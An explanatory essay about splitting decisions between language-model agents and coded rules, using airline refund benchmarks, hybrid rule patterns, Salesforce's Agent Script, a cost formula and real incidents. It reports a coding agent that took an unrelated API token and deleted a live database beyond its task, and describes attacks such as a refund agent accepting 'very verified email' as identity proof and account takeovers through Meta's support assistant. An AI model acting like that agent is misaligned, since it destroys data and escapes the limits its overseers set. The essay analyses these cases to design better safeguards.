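# Which decisions should be taken away from a learned model entirely

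## What does it mean to take a decision away from a model?

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote. The best-known kind is the large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies have connected such models to booking systems, payment systems and patient records, where a model's output can move money or change a record. Many of these systems are hybrid designs, in which a learned model makes some decisions and fixed rules make others. A fixed rule is a condition in ordinary program code that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. A cash machine applies one when it refuses a withdrawal larger than the balance.

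An agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, such as a database or a payment system. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, for instance `cancel_ticket` with a ticket number. The model only writes the request, and a surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of whether agents do the same thing twice, uses a typical loop. The model receives its standing instructions (the prompt) and the user's task, then calls tools for at most ten rounds until it gives a final answer. Because the model writes each request before the function runs, a program can inspect the request first. Many engineers call this pre-action check a guardrail.

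In a workflow, code sets the sequence of steps in advance and calls a model only at chosen points. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes this from an agent, in which the model directs its own process. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses "workflow" more loosely, for any sequence of steps towards a user's goal, but it also doesn't call an application an agent unless the model controls the steps. A policy is the set of written requirements that an organisation wants its agent to follow.

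### A request to cancel and refund

A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a ticket and refund it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues included this situation in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of standard test tasks for customer-service agents. Barres, Dong and colleagues revised the benchmark in *τ²-Bench* (2025), and *AppSci-Bench* (2026) still scores agents on 50 cases converted from that version. A program plays the customer, and the agent reads and edits a mock reservations database. The agent succeeds if the database ends in exactly the right state and the agent has told the customer every fact the case requires.

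The policy in *τ²-Bench* runs to several pages, of which the part on cancelling is short. The agent must obtain the customer's user id, the reservation id and the reason for cancelling. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a human colleague. Otherwise it may cancel when at least one of four conditions holds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
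- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is for business class;
- the customer has travel insurance and the reason is one that the insurance covers, which means health or weather.

So what looks like one request contains at least five decisions.

| Decision | What settles it under the policy | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | A user id, which the customer must supply | Conversation and customer profile |
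| Has the customer flown any of the trip? | The status of each flight | Database |
| Is the fare refundable? | The four conditions above | Database, except for the reason for cancelling |
| How much should the airline pay? | The refund goes to the original payment method. Some customers can also get a certificate: $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight, $50 for a delayed one | Database, and what the customer complains about |
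| What should the agent say? | Only information from the customer or the tools, and no subjective comments | Conversation |

The policy sorts reasons for cancelling into a change of plan, a flight that the airline cancelled, and "other". Illness falls under "other" along with all remaining reasons, so a program that received only the category could not tell whether the insurance condition was met. A person or another system has to read what the customer wrote.

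Customers also argue, as in a sample conversation from *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025). A customer whose plans have changed has an uninsured ticket, bought more than a day ago, in basic economy, the cheapest class. None of the four conditions is met. The customer asks for a 10% refund, then for a voucher, then appeals to loyalty and reasonable exceptions, and the agent declines each time. Persistence should plainly have some effect on the reply, but none on the decision.

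### Four arrangements

Take the single question of whether to cancel this ticket. A designer can divide the work between model and code in four ways.

- The model decides alone. It reads the record and the policy and calls the cancel function, which carries out whatever arrives. *τ²-Bench* works like this: its policy warns the agent that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules.
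- The model proposes and a rule can refuse. The model writes the same tool call, but code compares it with the record before anything happens. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, give the example of a check that the user who asks for the cancellation is the owner of the ticket.
- The model supplies facts and a rule decides. The model turns the conversation into an entry such as "reason: illness", and code combines this with the record and works out whether to cancel.
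- The model has no part in the step. The customer presses a button, code reads the record and cancels or declines, and a model at most phrases the announcement.

These arrangements go by many names, and Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, catalogue thirteen variants.

Let x stand for the airline's records, m for the action the model writes, and A(x) for the set of actions the rules permit given x. When the model decides alone, the outcome is m. When a rule can block the model's action, the outcome is m if m is in A(x); otherwise nothing happens. When the model supplies facts, the outcome is f(x, e), where f is a fixed rule and e is the entry the model filled in. When the model is not involved, the outcome is f(x).

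Only the cases with f take the decision away from the model. A rule that can block actions only prevents the model from performing forbidden ones. The model still chooses among the permitted actions, which always include doing nothing. For example, an agent that wrongly tells an eligible customer that she cannot cancel makes no tool call for the rule to check. A check on tool calls also doesn't cover what the agent says, which can cost a company money. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled.

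Even the narrower claim holds only if every consequential action must pass through the check, with no other route to the same effect. Security engineers call this condition complete mediation. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its programming agent, that a check attached to the file-editing tools does not run when the model changes a file through a shell command.

The larger A(x) is, the more choice a refusal rule leaves the model. Suppose the check rejects every compensation certificate except one for exactly $100 per passenger. The model can then choose whether to offer a certificate but not its amount, so the refusal rule is effectively a deciding rule for the amount.

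A model that only supplies facts can still end up making the decision. Suppose an insured customer with no other ground for a refund writes that her father is ill and that she no longer feels like travelling. If the model classifies her reason as "health" or "change of plan", it has decided the refund, even if the system's design leaves that decision to rules. Handschuh and colleagues make it a principle that rules determine whether a model's statement counts, and one of their tests is whether the words the model quotes occur verbatim in the source. That test would catch an illness the model had invented, but it would not settle whether the father's illness is a health reason under the terms of the insurance.

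The ownership check has a similar weakness. In the version that Hong and colleagues built, the model fills in the user id that the code compares with the ticket's owner, so a model that copied the id from the reservation without asking the customer would pass the check. A login page outside the conversation would fix this, because the id would then come from x instead of e.

### The same rule in a prompt and in code

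In *τ²-Bench*, the program puts the whole policy in the model's standing instructions and tells the model to be helpful and always follow the policy. The model receives the rule about flown trips as text, and what it writes next depends on that text together with the customer's messages and everything else in its input. The rule makes a wrongful cancellation less likely. In code, the same rule is a few lines at the top of the cancel function that read the reservation and, if it shows a flown segment, return an error and change nothing. The customer's pleading cannot affect this check because its only input is the reservation record.

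Hong and colleagues compared putting a policy in the prompt with enforcing its rules in code on 50 airline tasks, including some in which the customer seeks a refund that the policy forbids. With the policy only in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o broke at least one rule that code could have enforced in 52% of runs. The newer GPT-5 did so in 20%, and in a further 10% the result was unclear. With the rules in code, the figure was zero for both models, but this was guaranteed because the study defined a violation as a tool call that the checks reject. Both models are old, and the drop from 52% to 20% suggests that later models err even less often. That may be good enough for an airline. But Hong and colleagues argue that where a single leaked patient database would be a disaster, the system must be able to rule an action out, which a low error rate does not do.

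Anthropic gives Claude Code users much the same advice. *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for something that must never happen. Claude will follow the instruction most of the time, but it can fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or under prompt injection, where an outsider puts text in the model's input to make it follow their instructions. The product's documentation describes written instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". For blocking an action regardless of what Claude decides, Anthropic recommends a script that runs before the tool call. The script receives the tool's name and proposed arguments, and can deny the call.

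Prompted rules are still useful. The airline policy also forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A programmer would have to define what counts as asking before coding that rule, but a model can apply it tolerably well as written.

### What "deterministic" does and does not mean

Engineers often call a coded rule deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The output can still be wrong. Suppose a programmer implements the 24-hour condition by checking whether the booking has today's date. A customer who books at 11 p.m. and asks at 3 p.m. the next day, sixteen hours later, will be refused every time she asks that day.

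Setting a model's temperature to zero does not by itself make the model deterministic. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word), and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. In 2025 Horace He asked an openly available model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to say something about the physicist Richard Feynman. He still got 80 different answers, as reported in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

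Rounding causes the answers to vary. Computers keep only so many digits of a number, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Horace He changed the computation so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the computation ran more slowly. Anthropic tells developers that its models are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0.

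A language model can be made deterministic, but that would not turn it into a fixed rule in the sense that matters to the airline. A deterministic model gives the same answer to identical inputs, but two customers with the same ticket will hardly ever write the same message, and the model would still respond to their wording. The coded rule about flown trips ignores the wording altogether. But even a deterministic rule can give one customer two different answers if it depends on an entry from a model and the model fills in that entry differently on a second reading.

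### Giving the decision to a person

A decision taken away from a model can go to a person instead of to code. Under the airline policy, a partly flown trip goes to a human agent, and the law requires a person for some decisions. An OpenAI guide advises companies to keep people involved in sensitive or irreversible actions, such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments, until they have grounds to trust the AI agent. The guide also gives refund approval as an example of a nuanced judgement that suits agents better than rules. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the agent assembles and weighs the case and a person releases the money.

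In *τ²-Bench*, the model decides whether a case goes to a person. It calls a transfer tool when the request seems to fall outside what it can handle. If it misreads a flown segment as unflown, the case never reaches a person. The decision is taken away from the model only when code does the routing, for example when the cancel function finds a flown segment and opens a file for the staff without waiting for the model. The checks in Claude Code allow for this, since a script can either deny a call or return "ask", which puts the proposed action before the user for approval.

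The customer also has a decision to make. The policy requires an explicit yes before any change to a booking. If the model requests and interprets that confirmation, it can misread the reply and cancel a trip the customer meant to keep. Hong and colleagues would have code request the confirmation and block the cancellation until it arrives.

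## How are fixed rules and language models combined?

When code asks a customer to confirm and a model interprets her reply, the code and the model depend on each other. Handschuh and colleagues describe thirteen ways to combine the two, which they call patterns. Eleven come from applications of FrameX, their own rule engine (a program that stores facts and derives conclusions from them by rules), and two come from entries to a hackathon in October 2026. The catalogue is more useful for understanding how such designs work than for judging how well they work, because seven of the patterns have no FrameX measurement of their own.

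In all thirteen, the rules call the model and receive its answer as data. The expert systems that researchers built in the 1970s and 1980s had rules but no model to extract facts from text. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, applied several hundred rules drawn from specialists, and a doctor had to type in the facts by answering its questions. Neuro-symbolic research later tried to join such rules to learned models, and in 2022 the computer scientist Henry Kautz classified the results by which part calls the other. In an agent, the model controls the process and calls code as tools. In a workflow, the code calls the model, and Handschuh and colleagues chose this arrangement because it makes decisions easier to account for.

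### What passes between the rules and the model

Four moves make up every pattern. Suppose the airline's code needs to know why a customer wants to cancel.

- **Request.** A rule whose conditions hold issues a request to a model or another tool. The model receives only what the rule puts into the request, here perhaps the customer's message and a list of possible reasons.
- **Receipt.** The answer returns as a dated record that belongs to this request. Nothing else from outside reaches the rules.
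- **Accept.** A rule turns the answer into a fact, refuses it with a reason, or leaves the matter unknown.
- **Ask.** A rule puts a question to a person, or works out which evidence would settle an open matter. The reply again arrives as a receipt.

Handschuh and colleagues also set five conditions, or invariants, that every pattern must keep:

1. Model text is data. The engine never runs a rule or a piece of code from a model unless a check has admitted it.
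2. The system stores every model answer with its date, prompt, model and inputs, so that people can replay and audit a run.
3. Rules decide whether a statement counts, which step comes next and when a task is complete.
4. Evidence decides acceptance. A rule may accept a statement because its quote occurs in the source, but not because the model reports high confidence.
5. Failures stay distinct. The record must show whether the call itself failed, the model replied in the wrong format, the model found the matter unclear, or the rules could not settle it.

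FrameX stores the model's answers and reuses them for identical requests until someone asks for a fresh one, which makes a run repeatable even though the model may not be. In practice, it is just as important that the code distinguish a failed request from a negative answer. If the model's server times out and the code treats the missing answer as "no valid reason", the customer loses her refund because of a network fault.

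### The model reads and a rule decides

Rules can draw conclusions from the facts in a contract or a letter, but they can't extract those facts from the text. In the pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call Model as Sensor, a rule requests that a language model read each waiting document. The model returns one row per statement, with the kind of statement, its value and a verbatim quote. The host, a program that runs alongside the rule engine, searches the document for each quote. A rule then accepts the row if the host found the quote and if this kind of document can establish this kind of fact. In their sample program, a contract can establish only who the customer and the provider are, so the rule rejects a row stating that Swiss law governs the agreement, even if the statement is correct and the quote is genuine.

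In the airline example, a customer has logged in and opened her booking, an insured economy ticket that she bought ten days ago and hasn't used. She writes, "I've come down with flu and can't fly on Friday." The airline hasn't cancelled the flight, so under the policy in *τ²-Bench* she can get a refund only through her insurance.

The model receives the passenger's message and a list of reasons such as "health", "weather" and "change of plan". It does not receive the policy, the fare or the insurance status. It returns "health" with the quote "come down with flu". The code finds the quote in her message and accepts the reason. It then reads the booking, applies the four conditions for cancelling and grants the refund. The code uses her message only to establish why she is cancelling and takes what she bought from the booking, so claiming to be a business-class passenger would not help her.

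The rule decides the refund, but the outcome can depend on one word from the model, as it does for the customer whose father is ill. With a business-class ticket, the outcome would have been the same whichever reason the model chose from the list. Handschuh and colleagues concede that a plausible but wrong reading passes every check in this design, and that catching it takes a second reader, either a person or a cross-check.

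The four conditions can be written in a form that people other than engineers can read. In *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, Porcelli (2026) combines language models with decision tables in DMN, a standard notation for business decisions, so that managers own the decision logic while engineers maintain the system around it.

### The model proposes and rules admit or refuse

An agent that works through a task needs more freedom than a model that reads documents. Under Model Proposes, Rules Dispose, the model suggests one action at a time, and the host carries it out only if a rule allows it. Handschuh and colleagues illustrate this with a university assistant that has to tell an applicant, Nora, which documents a master's programme requires. The prompt lists three actions: look up the requirements, send Nora an offer of admission, and finish. The task permits only the first and last.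 If the model proposes sending the offer, a rule blocks it, and the next request to the model includes the reason. The task stops after four steps. The model can't end it successfully just by saying it is done, because a rule allows "finish" only if a look-up has succeeded.

When a rule refuses a model's proposal, returning the reason gives the model a chance to make a better one. Hong and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why their agents completed at least as many tasks with coded rules as without them. When few options are allowed, Handschuh and colleagues advise working them out first and letting the model choose among them, so it doesn't waste turns on refused proposals. No one has yet measured the effect of this approach separately.

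For the customer with flu, the model now receives the whole conversation, the policy and the results of any look-ups. It concludes that she qualifies, gets her confirmation and writes a call to `cancel_reservation` with her booking number. From this call and the booking record, the code can check that she hasn't flown and has insurance, but it can't check that she is ill because the call doesn't include a reason for cancelling.

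The designer can then have the check refuse every cancellation that rests on insurance, have it rely on the model's reading, or have it require the model to add the reason and a quote to the call and test both as it would a sensor's answer. The difficulty is common in this policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which proposes a second model to check tool calls against the dialogue, counts 29 of the 43 requirements for the airline agent as dependent on the conversation or an earlier look-up. A check that receives only a call's arguments can test none of these, but one that can also query the database can test some of them.

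A model can write the refusal rules itself. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a gate in front of the six functions that change data in the airline benchmark. The agent's own model wrote 16 refusal rules from the policy document in a single call, and they gave the expected verdict in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The one miss shows why Handschuh and colleagues want such rules checked before they run, since a mistaken rule is applied as reliably as a correct one.

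### Rules choose each step

Some processes have a fixed order. For example, a nurse who takes emergency calls must ask about danger signs first, and a model that runs the whole call from a long prompt may skip questions. In the pattern Rules Steer the Model, rules determine the current step and call a model only within it. Handschuh and colleagues use two model calls per question. A dialogue model phrases the question, and after the person answers, a second call, the judge, checks the answer against a single criterion and returns "answered", "not answered" or "unclear". Rules then determine whether to go on, ask again or hand over to a human.

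In one recorded example, an admissions assistant asks which master's programme the applicant means, and the applicant replies "the Master". The judge returns "not answered" with its reason, and the rules have the dialogue model rephrase the question and ask once more. If the second attempt also fails, the case goes to an admissions officer. The judge's labels are deliberately not "yes" and "no", because those could be confused with the caller's answer. If a caller says "no" when asked about chest pain, the question has been answered, but a "no" from the judge could mean either that it wasn't answered or that the caller has no chest pain.

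In the refund example, the code first reads the booking. If any of the flights had already been flown, the code would open a file for the staff. None has, so it has the dialogue model ask the customer why she wants to cancel. The code then passes her reply to the judge with the criterion "Does the customer give illness or weather as the reason?" The judge returns "answered", and the code combines this with the insurance in the record. Next, the code has the dialogue model tell her the amount and ask for her agreement, and has a judge read her reply. The code then cancels the booking itself, as no model has access to a function that can cancel anything.

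| Design | What the model receives | What the code reads | Where the refund is decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads | Her message and a list of reasons | The booking, and the reason with its quote | In a rule, once the model has supplied the reason |
| Model proposes | The conversation, the policy and look-up results | The proposed call and the booking | In the model, within what the rules admit |
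| Rules steer | One question or one reply at a time | The booking, the current step and the judge's verdict | In a branch of the code, once the judge has given a verdict |

In all three designs, a model decides that flu is an illness. The designs differ in what else the model can get wrong. Suppose another customer booked 23 hours ago, but the model calculates 25. In the design where the model proposes the actions, it may turn her away without making a call that a rule could check. In the other two designs, code calculates how long ago she booked.

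Steering makes the system less flexible. If the customer with flu asks to move her trip to the following week, a flow without a branch for that can only repeat its question or pass her to the staff. The designer must foresee such requests or leave some steps open.

### Rules pass on what they can't decide

Most refund requests may be routine. Division by Competence lets rules settle the cases they cover and sends only the rest to a language model. Each rule can return true, false or unknown. Handschuh and colleagues give the example of three applicants to a programme that requires a recognised degree and English at level C1. The rules admit the first, who has both, and reject the second, whose record shows a failed English test. The third has a degree from Bologna and a score of 7.0 in IELTS, a different English test, and the rules reach no conclusion about her. Only her file goes to the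 model, which labels admission likely, unlikely or unclear and gives a reason. An admissions officer then receives the file with the model's assessment attached as a non-binding note.

The airline could handle the customer whose father is ill in the same way. Code would settle cases involving business-class tickets and recent bookings without a model, and her case would go to staff with a short assessment. If the same question kept getting the same answer, someone could turn that answer into a rule, and a smaller share of cases would need a model.

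Handschuh and colleagues insist that the trigger for transferring a case to a person must be an "unknown" from the rules, a conflict between rules, or the model's measured error rate on that task. The model's own confidence must never be the trigger, since a model can be confident about a case it has misread. They have only a demonstration run for this pattern, so the share of cases that would go to a person is not yet known.

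### The strictest verdict wins

Rules and a model can also assess the same case separately. A payment desk's rules can check limits and blocked accounts, for example, but can't detect a suspicious message in the payment's purpose field. The Fail-Safe Union pattern ranks the possible outcomes from least to most cautious as release, hold and block, and applies the more cautious of the two results.

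One payment in the example is for 8,400, above the limit of 5,000, so the rules return hold. Its purpose line reads in part "the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back". If the model returns block, the system blocks the payment. If the purpose line leads the model to return release, the payment stays on hold because of the amount. A missing or unreadable answer from the model counts as 1 (hold), so every payment waits until the model has answered.

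Adding another check can therefore never make the outcome less strict, but it can add false alarms. If the rules wrongly hold 3% of good payments and the model 4%, together they wrongly hold between 4% and 7%, depending on how many of their errors overlap. A model outage also stops all releases. For organisations that can't accept this, Handschuh and colleagues describe a milder version in which the rules alone decide while the model is unavailable. Their figures for the pattern are encouraging but come from hackathon entries that they did not rerun.

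The design suits decisions in which a wrongly strict outcome does far less harm than a wrongly lenient one. Handschuh and colleagues warn against using it where strictness itself is harmful, as when a system withholds an emergency call. An airline refund lies between these cases. Refusing an eligible customer breaks the policy, as does paying an ineligible one, so the strict outcome should be a referral to staff, not a refusal.

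### Agent Script, a commercial version

Salesforce sells software for managing customers, and Agentforce is its product for building agents. The company redesigned Agentforce to take many steps away from the model. The account of what went wrong before and what the new design achieves comes from Salesforce's own staff, who give examples but no measured comparison of the two designs.

Mui's *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* describes a refund agent from early 2025. An engineer testing it typed "my very valid and very verified email", and the agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. In the new design, a verification function must return success before the process can reach the refund step, so the customer's wording does not affect whether she counts as verified.

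Salesforce describes the earlier Agentforce as a loop in which the model chose every step based on the user's latest message. Identical requests could lead to different steps, so an agent that passed its tests could behave differently with customers. Even a simple conversation needed at least three model calls, and a task with several steps needed five or more. Agents lost details that customers had already supplied, or sent customers back to steps they had finished. Companies in regulated industries had no fixed procedure to show an auditor.

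The redesigned product, on general release since February 2026, includes a language called Agent Script. A script contains logic instructions, which run as code, and prompt instructions, which go to the model. The system converts the script into a graph of steps and calls the model only at steps that contain a prompt instruction.

Salesforce's main example is a bank transfer. Code checks that the customer has named both accounts and a positive amount, that the amount is within the transfer limit, and that the balance covers it. A variable called `validation_passed` starts as false and becomes true only when every check has succeeded. Until then, the transfer function is not in the model's list of tools. Once it is, the accounts and the amount come from stored variables, not from the model's reading of the conversation. The model can therefore propose only a transfer that code has already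 checked.

The guarantee depends on how the script is written. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that opens such a gate. Developers must also close the gate after use, or the model may call the same function repeatedly, which would be a serious fault if the function moves money. If an action's output goes straight to the user, the platform skips the block of code that should run after the model finishes, including any check in it.

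Kharrat and van Leuken, two product managers at Salesforce, describe six levels of control, each of which adds to the ones before it. They place Agent Script at the top.

| Level | What the builder adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptions of tasks and actions, from which the model chooses |
| 2 | Written instructions |
| 3 | Company data and documents |
| 4 | Variables that keep facts through a conversation |
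| 5 | Actions that run as ordinary code once the model calls them |
| 6 | Agent Script, which fixes conditions, sequences and mandatory actions |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for taking decisions away from the model. At level 5, a refund function may be entirely fixed code, but the model still chooses whether and when to call it, a choice the script can make at level 6.

Not every line in a script is binding, however. Kharrat and van Leuken give the example of a legal disclaimer that the model "cannot summarize". Their sample puts the disclaimer after a vertical bar, which marks text for the model, and Salesforce's guide for software architects warns that such lines carry no guarantee. A company that must show the disclaimer word for word should have code print it.

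In December 2025, before the redesign was complete, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, the marketing executive Sanjna Parulekar said the company had trusted the models more a year earlier, and pointed to their randomness and tendency to ignore instructions. Agents also strayed from their task when users asked distracting questions.

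Salesforce denied that this was a loss of trust. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of its AI business, told Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, that a language model alone had never been sufficient and that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. Both executives were selling a product whose main attraction was control over the model, and they were speaking of the models of 2025. The company is also still pursuing autonomy. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, reported that a new part of Agentforce lets agents work towards a goal well beyond a single conversation.

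Even within Salesforce, people disagree about where a designer should start. The architects' guide tells developers to code every step they can express as a rule and leave the rest to the model. Kharrat and van Leuken would start with levels 1 to 5, watch the logs, and script only the processes that the agent handles inconsistently. They fear that too much scripting turns an agent back into a rigid chatbot, and that a single script for 500 kinds of IT request would be very hard to maintain. Their approach is sensible for questions about opening hours, but they would script payments and identity checks from the start. Refunds need the same treatment, because the airline has already paid by the time a mistake shows up in the logs.

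## Which features of a decision argue for taking it away?

It is easy to assign payments and identity checks to a fixed rule, and the tone of a reply to the model. Most decisions fall between these. Six features help sort them: how much a mistake would lose, whether anyone can undo it, whether a programmer can write the right answer as a condition on available data, whether people will try to deceive the model, whether someone will later need proof of how the decision was made, and who is answerable for it.

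*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives a longer list, with eleven characteristics of a task that people or AI agents should weigh before delegating it. "Criticality" is how severe the consequences are if the task goes wrong, and "reversibility" is how fully someone can undo its effects. "Verifiability" is how easily someone can check the result, and "subjectivity" is how much success depends on preference. Others, such as duration and cost, matter more for choosing among agents than for choosing between a model and a rule.

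Tomašev and colleagues also propose how a system should respond when an agent fails at a task. If the task's effects can be undone, the system may give the task to another agent. If the task is both critical and irreversible, the system must stop or call a person. A short, predictable task with little at stake can skip the whole assessment, because assessing it would take more effort than the task is worth. The proposal draws on research into organisations and AI safety but has no experimental support. It also sets no figure for where "critical" begins, though a simple calculation can supply one.

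### How large must the loss be?

Suppose a model handles many similar requests and makes a harmful error in a share p of them, each costing L. A fixed rule would make harmful errors in a share q. It would also wrongly refuse a share r of requests, at a cost of C each in staff time or lost custom. On average the model costs pL per request and the rule costs qL + rC. If p is greater than q, the rule is cheaper when

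L > rC / (p − q).

As an illustration, if p = 1%, q = 0.1%, r = 5% and C = $10, wrongful refusals cost 50 cents per request, and the rule saves money when a harmful error costs more than about $56.

| Cost of one harmful error | Model, average cost per request | Rule, average cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.20 | $0.52 |
| $56 | $0.56 | $0.56 |
| $500 | $5.00 | $1.00 |
| $10,000 | $100.00 | $10.50 |

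The threshold depends heavily on the gap between p and q. If a better model errs in 0.2% of cases instead of 1%, the threshold rises from $56 to $500. If the model errs no more often than the rule, no loss is large enough to justify the rule. As models improve, the decisions with the smallest potential losses are therefore the first to return to them. If writing and maintaining the rule costs $5,000 over 10,000 requests, that adds another 50 cents to each request and raises the original threshold from $56 to $111.

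It also matters whether the rule checks the model or replaces it. When a check can only block what the model proposes, harm gets through only if the model errs and the check misses the error, so q can't exceed p. In the example, a check that misses one harmful error in ten cuts the rate from 1% to 0.1%. A rule that replaces the model has no such limit and can easily be worse than the model. Models also refuse legitimate requests, so r should count only the refusals that the rule adds.

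These shares have to come from records of actual use. Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, the team logs error rates, review time and the faulty outputs that reviewers let through, and adjusts the agent's autonomy accordingly. The team must also be able to return a task to a person without friction or stigma, because organisations under pressure to be productive tend to hand more and more tasks to agents.

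Averages are a poor guide when a single loss could ruin someone. If an error costs $5 million and happens once in a million requests, it adds only $5 to the average cost of a request. But a company that handles 200,000 requests a year has an 18% chance of at least one such error in a year, and if it has $1 million in the bank, the error would bankrupt it before it could benefit from the savings on other requests. Most of the loss would then fall on its customers and creditors, so a company that counts only what it can lose itself will set L too low. For losses of this kind, it is more sensible to ask, as Hong and colleagues do, whether the system can rule the action out.

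### Can anyone undo it?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system. It found mismatched credentials and set out to fix them by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. Railway's system required no confirmation, and nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups on the same volume.

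The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of who they were.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited, so every token gave access to everything. Abdelwahab, answering for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that customers could create tokens for a single workspace or project, but conceded that the process did not make this choice obvious. Both sides agree that this token gave access to the whole account. Railway is the better source on whether narrower tokens existed, since it issues them.

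Crane still has a point, because the narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a program may act but not what it may do there. Only a separate sign-in for outside apps offers finer permissions. Even a token limited to the project that held the live database might have been able to delete it.

Nobody had authorized the agent to decide whether to delete live data. It was able to because it could run commands and had access to a working token. Its instructions banned destructive git commands (git tracks versions of code) unless the user asked for them, and the agent later wrote that it had broken this rule. Read literally, though, the ban doesn't cover a request to a hosting company such as Railway, so a filter on git commands would not have prevented the deletion. The check needed to be at Railway's delete function, where the damage would happen.

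Crane wants such functions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, for instance through a text message. That would have stopped the deletion, provided the agent had no access to the phone. Railway chose a delay. Its web dashboard already held every deletion for 48 hours so the customer could undo it, but a request sent by a program took effect at once. Only one of the two routes to deletion had the safeguard, which is a clear failure of complete mediation. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

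A delay has a big advantage over most rules, because nobody has to specify in advance which deletions are mistakes. It reduces L without changing the model's error rate. It also inconveniences honest users very little, since someone who wants a volume deleted only has to wait two days.

PocketOS got its data back because Railway kept separate backups for disasters. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, put the outage at 30 hours and the recovery at two days. The backups, a precaution that had nothing to do with AI, made it possible to reverse a deletion that everyone involved had thought was permanent. But nobody can recall a leaked patient record, or an email once someone has read it.

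### Will anyone try to deceive it?

An ordinary customer may ask twice for a refund, but an attacker can ask a hundred times. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An average success rate over ordinary requests doesn't reflect this risk. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than 63%. A fixed rule that counts attempts and stops them at five would bring the chance down to about 5%.

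Retrying the same request won't get an attacker past a fixed rule that has no gap. If the rule does have a gap, an attacker who finds it once can use it against every account.

This seems to have happened at Instagram in the spring of 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. In the video, the attacker connected from an internet address near the victim's home town, requested a password reset, opened a chat with Meta's AI support assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code, which the attacker could use to set a new password.

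The Meta incident looks like a case of someone talking a model into a mistake. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, read it that way and compared such assistants to human support staff, who are eager to help and can be persuaded. But Meta's lawyer wrote in *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that the AI-assisted tool had worked as intended and the fault lay in separate code. That code should have rejected the request if the address the requester gave didn't match the one on the account. Because of a bug, the system sent the reset link anyway.

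The other evidence fits Meta's account, though Meta has an obvious interest in blaming a bug rather than its AI. The video, as Krebs on Security described it, shows a plain request and no persuasion, and Meta promised to fix the comparison of email addresses before relaunching the tool. So the AI gave strangers a convenient way to make the request and passed it on. A fixed rule decided whether the requester owned the account, and that rule was broken. The incident is therefore weak evidence that models are gullible, and much better evidence that moving a decision into code protects nobody until someone has tested the code, in this case by entering the wrong email address.

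The damage was large because the gap stayed open. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), which draws on internal Meta documents, reports that attackers breached some 20,000 of about 34,000 affected accounts and changed the user names of more than 3,500. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and dates the start of the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before the company discovered it on 31 May. In the Nebraska letter, Meta called its count for that state an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners.

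Measuring q on honest customers would not have revealed the problem. Most of them give the address already on their account, so the missing comparison would rarely have mattered. The same rule failed thousands of times under attack.

Attackers still could not enter accounts whose owners had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. This check didn't depend on the email address, so the bug did not disable it.

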